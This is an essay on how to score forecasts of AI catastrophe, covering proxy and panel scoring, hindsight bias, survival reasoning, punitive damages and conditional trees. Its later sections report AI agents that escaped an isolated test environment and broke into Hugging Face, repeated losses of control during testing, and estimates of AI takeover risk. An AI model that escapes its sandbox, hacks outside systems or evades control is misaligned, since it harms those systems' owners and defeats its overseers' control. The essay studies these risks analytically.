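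Lehmann's serious objection to tests of this kind is that the Good Judgment forecasters knew they would be scored on outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what the crowd would say. The tests show that a crowd's forecast can help measure accuracy when people are trying to be accurate, but not that people would still try if they knew the crowd's forecast would decide their score.

### Tests on people who knew how they would be scored

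*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial that avoids this objection. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters work in separate groups and earn rewards for predicting the other group's median forecast. The method is meant for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented.

The trial used ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The 1,284 participants were randomly assigned to three groups, and five people in each group would win $100. In one group the prizes went to the forecasters with the best Brier scores, and in another to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the winners were drawn at random.

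The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and lower is better. One measure uses only each person's central estimate, and the other uses the full range of values they gave.

| Group | Central estimate | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

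People scored against the panel did better than people who weren't scored. They did about as well as people scored on outcomes on central estimates, but somewhat worse on the full range ($p=0.03$). This suggests they still tried to work out the right answer even though only the panel's opinion counted toward their score.

Part of the reason may be that they trusted the panel. Lehmann points out that members of the public may assume superforecasters know better than they do, and would then predict the panel best by looking for the truth. Experts who think they know more than the panel may behave differently and be better at colluding. The superforecasters made their forecasts before the events, so the trial couldn't test how hindsight affects a panel.

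Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) tested several scoring rules on questions about rare events. Proxy scoring made people significantly more accurate than simply asking them for their forecasts, and worked about as well as the Brier score. This is encouraging for questions like Ana and Ben's, but it is only one study, and its proxy wasn't a retrospective panel.

Lehmann describes a less encouraging result from Gao and colleagues (2014), who paid players for answers that fitted well with other players' answers. The players soon learned to coordinate on dishonest answers that paid more, and were less truthful than people who received a fixed fee. Ana and Ben would find it harder to coordinate this way with a separate panel, but the panel's members could coordinate with each other if their pay depended on agreement.

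Karger and colleagues illustrate this danger with the question of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. If forecasters are paid only for matching each other, they could all answer zero without doing any work, and nobody would gain by changing their answer. They could also all research the question carefully and agree on 500 million. If everyone knows that at least one person will do the research regardless, the lazy answer no longer pays. A sponsor could therefore encourage careful work by appointing a few panel members who care about their reputation for it.

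Lehmann calls the evidence that such schemes work "sparse and weak" and says that nobody can recommend using them yet, partly because many are too complicated for participants to understand. A score based on the distance from a panel's ruling is at least easy to explain. Lehmann also argues that the schemes should be compared with simply asking people what they think, because outcome scores aren't available for questions that never resolve. By that standard, Karger's and Atanasov's trials modestly support scoring forecasters against a good panel.

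### What hindsight bias does to the scores

The panels in those trials didn't know the outcomes. Suppose a retrospective panel does, and its ruling moves 30% of the way from the justified probability to the outcome. (In Fischhoff's study of the Gurkha war, knowing that the British had won moved the average estimate about 35% of the way to certainty. In the drawbridge experiment the shift was only about 4%.) If the justified probability is 10%, the panel rules

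$$10\%+0.3\times(100\%-10\%)=37\%$$

when the event happens and

$$10\%-0.3\times10\%=7\%$$

when it doesn't. The average is still right if events do occur 10% of the time:

$$0.1\times37\%+0.9\times7\%=10\%.$$

This kind of hindsight bias doesn't give a forecaster a reason to lie. If she believes the probability is 10%, she expects the panel to rule 10% on average, so her best report is 10%.

The bias does make the scores depend partly on luck again. An unbiased panel that ruled 10% would give Ben the better logarithmic score whether or not there was a catastrophe. The biased panel gives Ana the better score in the nine cases out of ten when nothing happens, because it then rules 7%, which is below the 8% at which they tie. Ben still does better on average, but that doesn't help him on a single question. Even so, the rulings vary much less than outcomes do, with a standard deviation of 9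 percentage points instead of 30.

The average ruling is right only because the panel moves the same share of the way toward the outcome whether or not the event happens. Suppose the panel starts at 10%, moves 30% of the way to 100% if the event happens, and stays at 10% if it doesn't. Its rulings are then 37% and 10%. A forecaster who believes the event has a 10% chance expects an average ruling of 12.7%, and so should report 12.7%.

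Hindsight bias does more harm when the panel judges only one kind of case. If it judges only non-events, it rules 7% every time. A forecaster who believes 10% should say 7%, and more questions won't reveal the mistake, because there are no rulings of 37% to balance the low ones. If the panel meets only after disasters, as official inquiries usually do, it rules 37% every time.

If we knew the size of the bias, we could undo it. Subtracting 30% of the outcome (counted as 100% or 0%) from the ruling and dividing by 0.7 turns both 37% and 7% back into 10%. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, proved a similar result for a yes-or-no record that is wrong at known rates, such as a list of coups that misses some and includes others that never happened. Correcting the score for these errors makes honest reporting the best strategy again. But a sponsor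 would have to measure the panel's hindsight bias before correcting it, and couldn't use cases without events to measure how far an event shifts the panel's rulings.

### The forecaster who is ahead of the panel

A panel can also be wrong because its members understand the subject less well than the forecaster does. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster had good reasons to give AI a 40% chance of winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median was 2.3%. Her quadratic penalty against that median would have been 0.14, and somebody who copied the median would have had none. AI did win gold, so against the outcome her penalty would have been 0.36 and the copier's 0.95.

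If she knew in 2022 that the median would decide her score, she would score best by reporting a probability close to 2.3%. The sponsor would then lose the most useful forecast without knowing it.

Gooen's panel would read the forecasters' arguments before ruling, so a forecaster could try to persuade it. Karger and colleagues hope that large teams will find most private information for themselves. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. A large team may find articles this way, but it probably won't come up with the same original ideas. If each person has a 1% chance of thinking of the same argument, there is a 61% chance that nobody does.

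One remedy is for the sponsor to compensate a forecaster who scored poorly against the panel's ruling if the event later happens. But if the sponsor pays more to people whose forecasts were further above the ruling, forecasters who agree with the panel have a reason to exaggerate. Forecasting slightly above the ruling adds almost nothing to a squared penalty, and it earns a payment if the event happens. To remove that temptation, the sponsor would also have to charge people for high forecasts when the event doesn't happen, which amounts to scoring them on outcomes.

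A sponsor could also test the panel on questions that do resolve. The panel would rule on many ordinary questions along with the important ones, and the sponsor would compare its rulings with how often the events happened. Forecasters would then have a better idea of whether to trust the panel, and the sponsor could replace a bad panel or correct its bias.

The panel mustn't know the outcomes of the test questions. If the justified probability is 10%, a panel that always rules 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.09. A panel with hindsight bias that rules 37% when the event happened and 7% when it didn't gets 0.044, which looks twice as good because the panel knew the outcomes. A fairer test would use old questions that the members have never heard of. To measure hindsight bias, the sponsor could tell half the members how each question turned out and compare their rulings with the other half's.

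Such tests need many questions. When the justified probability is 10%, detecting a bias of 5 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 150 questions. At 1%, detecting a bias of half a point takes about 1,600. In practice, the sponsor would have to test the panel on more common events and hope that its judgment was just as good on rare ones.

A scorer can also combine rulings and outcomes. Lehmann describes *Full Accuracy Scoring*, a method that Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock proposed in 2023, which scores resolved questions against outcomes and open questions against a proxy. They tested it on two past tournaments and found that it predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their past results alone, especially when few questions had resolved. The proxy scores predicted accuracy extremely well in one tournament but barely in the other, and Lehmann notes that the paper doesn't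 explain why.

The sponsor could also combine the two scores on the same question. Suppose the outcome score counts for 30% and the score against an unbiased ruling counts for 70%. The gap between Ana's and Ben's combined scores then equals the gap they would have if scored against a panel whose ruling moved 30% of the way to the outcome. The hindsight bias in the earlier example therefore works like a mixed score that nobody chose or announced.

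Mixing the outcome and the panel's ruling in the score only partly helps forecasters who know more than the panel, because their best report still lies between their own belief and the ruling they expect. If Ben believes 20% and expects the panel to rule 5%, his best report under equal weights is 12.5%. The outcome would have to count for more than two thirds of the score for his best report to exceed 15%.

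But a large weight on the outcome also makes the score depend more on luck. For the panel with 5 points of bias and 5 points of noise, the most accurate mixture gives the outcome about 5% of the weight on a single question, half at 35 questions and about three quarters at 100. With 5% of the weight on the outcome, Ben would do best to report about 6%. On a single question, the sponsor therefore has to choose between a score that measures forecasts accurately and one that gives Ben a reason to report what he believes.

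## Which method suits questions about AI catastrophe

Forecasts about AI call for different methods depending on whether anyone could check the outcome. Some concern results that anyone can check next year, while others concern events that would leave nobody to score the forecast. Ana and Ben's question could still be scored, because a million deaths would leave billions of people to look up the answer.

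### Extinction and permanent takeover

Suppose Ana and Ben instead estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2040. If it does, neither of them will ever receive a score, so each cares only about the penalty that would follow if people survive. For a forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$, the expected Brier penalty used to be $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$. The first term no longer matters to her, which leaves

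$$(1-q)p^2.$$

The expected penalty is smallest at $p=0$ whatever the forecaster believes, so she does best to say that extinction is impossible, even if she thinks it almost certain. The log score has the same flaw. Lehmann gives the example of a policymaker who asks experts how likely a pandemic is to cause a global catastrophe. The experts would have little interest in a reward that arrives after the catastrophe, and a bigger reward wouldn't help, because nobody would collect it.

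One way around this is for Ana to pay first. She could give Ben $100 in 2027, and he could promise to repay a larger sum in 2041 if humanity is still here. Ben thinks there is only an 80% chance that he'll have to repay, so he should accept any repayment up to $125. Ana thinks there is a 98% chance, so she needs at least $102. A repayment of $110 suits them both, and Ben's willingness to promise it suggests that he believes his own estimate. But the terms also depend on interest rates and on whether Ana trusts Ben to repay her after 14 years. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the fair repayment is only ten cents above the loan, and interest rates and trust would affect the terms far more than the risk does.

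A panel gives forecasters a better incentive. If Ana expects the panel to settle on $r$, her expected penalty is $(1-q)(p-r)^2$, which is smallest when she reports $p=r$ instead of zero. She is still scored only if people survive, but she now has a reason to report the probability she thinks a careful panel would reach.

But the panel meets only if people survive, so hindsight bias would make all its rulings too low. The sponsor could reduce the bias by asking for the ruling in 2028, after only one quiet year, instead of in 2041. Forecasters would also get their scores in time to learn from them. However, a panel in 2028 would know little more than Ana and Ben did.

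### What survival tells the survivors

A panel that meets in 2041 must also decide whether its own survival is evidence about the risk. By ordinary reasoning, survival favours Ana over Ben by the same 1.2 to 1 as any other quiet period. Some people object that survivors could not have observed anything else. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term *anthropic shadow* for the resulting gap in the evidence, since no species will find a species-ending disaster in its own past, however common such disasters are. If this means that survivors were certain to observe survival on either forecast, the ratio is 1 to 1 and their survival favours neither forecast.

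The usual reply is a story by the philosopher John Leslie in which all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss their prisoner. Although the prisoner could not have observed his own death, he should still suspect that they missed on purpose, because that would make his survival far more likely than bad aim would.

If 100 inhabited planets face a 2% risk of extinction and another 100 face a 20% risk, about 98 of the safer planets and 80 of the more dangerous ones will still have people on them afterwards. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should think there is a 55% chance ($98/178$) that it's the safer kind, and ordinary reasoning gives the same answer.

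The objection is stronger if all the planets face the same unknown risk. There would then be survivors somewhere whether the risk was 2% or 20%, so knowing that somebody survived doesn't help us estimate it. But a panel in 2041 would know more specifically that the people of this planet, who were alive and at risk in 2027, survived. That seems to be evidence about the risk, so the 1.2 to 1 ratio is probably still right. This is less clear for disasters in the distant past that would have stopped humans from evolving, because no humans were alive then to be at risk.

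The dispute hardly matters for a single question, where it only determines whether a judge who started undecided ends up at 50% or 55% for Ana. It matters more over a long record without a catastrophe. Both sides could then learn from near-disasters that killed no one, as the nuclear regulator does with accident precursors.

### A high risk within three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano said it was hard to say what counted as a high risk, but he put the risk at "something like a coin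 flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down.

Christiano gave another figure a week later in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen.

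Suppose there has been no takeover by late 2029. To use outcome resolution, a judge first has to turn Christiano's "high risk" into a number. If it means 50%, Christiano gets a Brier score of 0.25, and a sceptic who said 1% gets 0.0001. Although the scores are far apart, the outcome was only $0.99/0.50$, or about 2, times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under Christiano's. A judge who started with equal confidence in both forecasts would end up 66% confident in the sceptic's. If governments had slowed AI development in the meantime, Christiano's forecast wouldn't apply, and the judge should void it instead of marking it wrong.

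After an AI takeover, people may be alive but no longer in control of anything, including how forecasts are scored. They may also disagree about whether a takeover has happened. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI resisting control could leave the public unsure whether to blame AI, a government or a technology company. Christiano's definition of takeover also depends on what would happen if people tried to stop the systems. If nobody had tried by 2029, a judge that year could wrongly record that no takeover had happened.

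A retrospective panel could make more progress by taking the forecast apart. Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. Assume that a takeover requires superintelligence. If the risk of takeover on that path is above 10%, then the chance of a takeover *given* superintelligence must be above

$$\frac{0.10}{0.33}\approx 30\%.$$

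By November 2027, people will probably know whether superintelligence has arrived. If it hasn't, and developers haven't slowed down, that favours someone who gave it a 5% chance over someone who gave it 33%, by $0.95/0.67$, or 1.4 to 1. The panel would then only need to judge the 30%, by asking what people knew in 2026 about controlling systems more capable than themselves. It might well find that the evidence allowed a wide range of answers, but this question is narrower than whether the risk was "high".

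### Catastrophes that leave judges alive

Ana and Ben's original question has no such problem with incentives, because someone will be there to score it whether or not the catastrophe happens. Outcome resolution therefore gives both of them a reason to be honest. A panel adds most if nothing happens, because the score is then weak evidence of who forecast better. After a catastrophe the score is much stronger evidence, and the panel should rely heavily on estimates that its members wrote down beforehand.

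People are already arguing over a smaller case of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The state attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

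Outcome resolution can't settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the break-in happened. They disagree about how OpenAI should have judged the risk beforehand. "Entirely foreseeable" might mean that a break-in was 90% likely, or that it was 2% likely and OpenAI should have guarded against it. Under Hand's formula, a 2% risk would be enough to require better isolation if the isolation cost less than the expected harm. OpenAI's reply may help show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but if every major lab had identified the problem, it is harder to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

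A panel would have to sort the evidence by date. The attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Incidents that OpenAI knew about before the break-in, or should have noticed, belong in the file. Later incidents help show how dangerous the testing really was, just as the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid helped show how dangerous that reactor was, but OpenAI couldn't have taken them into account in early July.

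The panel would also need to know how many tests there were. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 1 in 100 if there were 8,000 tests, but 1 in 100,000 if there were 8 million. The attorney general accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. With those details and the number of tests, the panel could attempt a rough version of the nuclear regulator's analysis. It could also check itself for hindsight bias by giving the file to a language model whose training data ended before July 2026.

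The court may never state a probability, because California is suing under laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, and a judge could decide the case on whether OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a rule that would require courts to name the probability that was justified beforehand. In an essay for Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Ordinary damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster is even worse. After extinction, no court would exist to award damages.

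Weil therefore proposes to "pull forward" the liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that is related to an uninsurable risk and that the company can afford to pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

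In the simplest version, suppose releasing a system carries a 10% chance of an accident that the company can pay for, and a 1 in 1 million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million. The company will face a court only if the accident happens, so the punitive damages should be

$$\frac{0.000001\times\$10\text{ trillion}}{0.10}=\$100\text{ million}.$$

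With a 10% chance of paying $100 million, the company expects to pay $10 million when it decides whether to release the system.

This requires more of a court than negligence law does. In the barge case, the judge only had to decide whether the risk was above a threshold. Here, the damages rise in proportion to the probability of the larger disaster, so a court that can't tell 1 in 1 million from 1 in 100,000 doesn't know whether to award $100 million or $1 billion. Hindsight can also push the award in either direction. A jury that knows the accident happened may think it was 20% likely instead of 10%, which halves the damages, but the accident may also make the larger disaster seem more likely than it was, which raises them.

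Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a warning shot, since there would be no smaller case to attach the damages to. He also thinks courts couldn't hold a leading lab responsible for the harm that results if its progress leads rivals to race.

Another objection is that companies might eliminate the warning shots without making a disaster much less likely. For example, a company could train its agents never to break into other companies' computers without changing whatever might lead a more capable system to seize power. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen. He answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk, and should be highest where preventing the smaller harm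 would also help prevent the larger one. That seems right in principle, but the court would have to estimate another quantity with little data.

Other scholars would give courts a smaller role. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, responds to three who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. By February 2026, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026), he was presenting punitive damages alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The required insurance would increase with how dangerous a model's capabilities could be. Neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance requires a court to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, although insurers would have to price the risks they cover.

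### Warnings that people heed

Outcome scoring penalizes Ben if his 20% alarms governments into imposing safeguards in 2028 and nobody has died by 2041.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that change what they predict. Sometimes no such forecast can be right. In the paper's simplified Covid example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. Many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to few cases, a forecast of 10% leads to many, and every other number fails in the same way. The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving two conditional forecasts, that many cases are certain without distancing and that few are certain with it. Both are correct whatever the policymakers do.

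Ben should therefore have given separate numbers too. Suppose he thought the risk was 30% without safeguards and 5% with them, and that there was a 40% chance governments would act. His overall forecast was then

$$0.6\times30\%+0.4\times5\%=20\%.$$

A panel that rules on what the risk would be without safeguards should compare its ruling with Ben's 30%. If he published only the 20%, the panel has no forecast of that risk to compare with its ruling.

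Conditional forecasts are still hard to score on outcomes, because only one of the conditions comes true and the forecast can affect which one. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail here. Suppose a government will buy a safeguard if Ana puts the risk without it above 5%. She believes the risk is 4% without the safeguard and zero with it. If she says so, the government doesn't buy it, and her expected Brier score is $0.04\times0.96=0.0384$. If she says 6% instead, the government buys the safeguard, so nobody can test the 6%. She is then scored on her forecast of zero, and expects a perfect score of 0. She can therefore improve her expected score by exaggerating the risk, even though this leads the government to buy a safeguard she thinks isn't worth buying.

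Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to tie the forecaster's pay to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, so that Ana would share the cost of a wasted safeguard. The other is to score her on an unbiased estimate of the squared gap between her forecast and the true probability. That removes the luck term of 0.0384, her only gain from exaggerating. But an unbiased estimate requires at least two independent outcomes under the same conditions. An inspector of a hundred similar factories could get them, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe can't, because AI has only one history.

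A panel can fill that gap by ruling on both conditions, including the one that never came about. If its rulings are unbiased and equally noisy for both, Ana gains nothing by steering the government. This makes a panel the natural choice for warnings that people heed, though it must rule on a world that nobody observed. The best evidence would come from companies or countries that ignored the warning. Without such cases, the panel would depend on testimony from Ben and from the officials who paid for the safeguards, all of whom would prefer a finding that the danger was real.

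### Milestones and warning signs

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to score than forecasts on Christiano's takeover question, where a "yes" might leave nobody able to use the result. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post by the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. We should know the answer in January 2028. If we compare the middle of that range, 50%, with a sceptic's 5%, a "yes" favours the AI Futures Project by 10 to 1 and a "no" favours the sceptic by 1.9 to 1.

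Whoever writes the question still has to define "virtually all tasks" and decide whether the forecast is void if companies deliberately slow down. One solution is to name a judge in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute will settle one XPT question by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The rule is simple, but it requires forecasters to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the progress of AI.

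Milestones also let forecasters correct themselves quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In August, even the fastest of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, the group inferred from a METR report that AI was speeding up progress by that much. They said their model had been wrong, looked for the cause and moved their predicted dates earlier.

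Even that outcome was an estimate. METR thought Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, a forecast's miss can be useful without being measured exactly. From 18 months of results, Todd derives the rule of thumb that what AI company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. A panel that meets in 2041 would provide that kind of lesson too late.

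The harder task is to connect milestones to catastrophe. A *conditional tree* does this by asking how likely a near-term event is, and then how likely the catastrophe would be with and without it. Suppose Ana and Ben choose a warning sign that will resolve by 2030:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the warning sign | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 11% | 35% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 1% | 5% |
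| Overall chance of catastrophe | 2% | 20% |

Each overall forecast is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of the sign. If the sign appears, it favours Ben's first forecast over Ana's by 5 to 1, and the gap between their estimates of the catastrophe narrows from a factor of ten to about three. If it doesn't appear, Ana's first forecast looks better by 1.8 to 1, and the gap narrows to a factor of five. Either way, they learn something years before 2041. But the outcome tests only the top row. A panel would still have to judge whether Ana was right that the catastrophe would be 11% likely after the warning sign.

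In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the risk. A question scored highly on *value of information* if a forecaster expected the answer to change their estimate a lot, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly wouldn't happen scored poorly.

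The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the researchers' questions were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question, so even learning its answer would leave the superforecasters with most of their uncertainty about extinction.

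Another question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI system that has shown power-seeking behaviour, such as manipulating people, spreading copies of itself or hacking. The Hugging Face break-in involved at least one of these behaviours and happened within three years of the study's end. Whether it would count depends on how much the response cost and whether anyone had to disable the agents.

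The method has weaknesses. The sample was very small, the participants were either sceptical superforecasters or highly concerned experts, and all of them were predicting how their own views would change. A warning sign may change their minds less than they predicted once it has happened. The researchers suggest checking this as questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### Combining the methods

The conditional trees came out of a larger plan that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022. They suggested tournaments that would score short-term questions on outcomes and all other questions on how well forecasters predict one another's forecasts. They called the outcome scores the gold standard and the other scores the silver standard.

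Every long-range question would be paired with a "shadow" question. Forecasters would give their own probability for an event in, say, 2040, then predict another team's median forecast. They would get their score on the second question within days. On short-term questions, the organizers could compare these scores with scores based on what actually happened, and so learn how far to trust the shadow scores when the outcome isn't yet known.

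Teams would also compete to write conditional trees, and each branching question would receive an *evidence ratio*. This is how much the answer changes the average forecast of a later event, divided by how much forecasters still disagree once they know the answer. In one invented example, the average forecast of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. If forecasts typically vary by 10 percentage points within each branch, the ratio is $35/10=3.5$. A question about who wins a baseball championship would score close to zero because the answer would barely change the forecast.

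In another contest, each team would write explanations and earn credit for making the other team's forecasts more accurate. If a member of the other team raises her forecast from 10% to 40% after reading an explanation and the event happens, her Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.36, and the writing team gains 0.45. Karger and colleagues also recommend a version held after the outcomes are known, in which teams explain which forecasts failed and how much credibility each school of thought should lose. This version is close to a retrospective panel and is just as exposed to hindsight.

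Finally, teams would estimate how much each policy would reduce a risk if governments adopted it immediately. This assumption keeps forecasters from confusing whether a policy would work with whether politicians would pass it in time. The best policy removes the most absolute risk per dollar, so halving a 1 in 1,000 risk is worth a hundred times as much as halving a 1 in 100,000 risk.

The plan suits AI catastrophe because it applies outcome scores wherever they work and doesn't wait until 2041 to judge the rest. Its last part, which relies on agreement between teams, is the weakest. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement is "no guarantee of truth", because teams may share the same misconceptions, and that this problem is worst for policies, where answers can never be checked against an outcome. They also say nobody knows how quickly the link between short-term indicators and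 long-term risks fades. In the XPT, near-term accuracy hardly correlated with views on long-term risk, which suggests that the link may be weak.

### Ruling without a tested model

Someone could accept all of this and still think no panel should put a number on extinction or takeover. The nuclear regulator had decades of records on pumps, valves and power cuts, yet its older models greatly underestimated the chance of a clogged drain. No model of an AI takeover has passed a comparable test. A ruling of 8% would mostly reflect the panel members' opinions. Once they published it, forecasters would have a reason to copy it, a government might compare it with its 5% threshold, and a court using Weil's formula would multiply it by trillions of dollars.

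The main reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the decision. A government that declines to buy the safeguard because the risk is unknown is acting as if the risk were below 5%. A court that awards nothing for an uninsurable risk is treating its probability as zero. A panel can also sometimes reject a forecast without having its own model, as Feynman did with the shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

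The objection seems right about single numbers that decide who gets paid or how much a company owes. It is less convincing against rulings on the separate parts of a forecast. A panel with access to test records could estimate how often agents escape from their test environments, and others could check its estimate against later tests. The panel could not check an estimate of how likely an escaped agent is to take over, but it could publish a range and the assumption behind each end.

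| Kind of question | Scoring on the outcome | Ruling by a panel | What to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent takeover | Rewards forecasts of zero | Meets only after survival, so hindsight pulls it down | Early rulings on parts of the forecast, as ranges; milestones |
| Catastrophe with survivors | Rewards honesty, but a quiet period says little | Can assess the evidence, but a disaster distorts its view | Outcome for the score; panel with estimates recorded in advance |
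| Risk that a warning helped reduce | Penalizes the successful warning | Can rule on the world without precautions | Conditional forecasts and a panel |
| Milestone or warning sign | Works well and gives quick feedback | Needed only for the link to catastrophe | Outcome, with a conditional tree |
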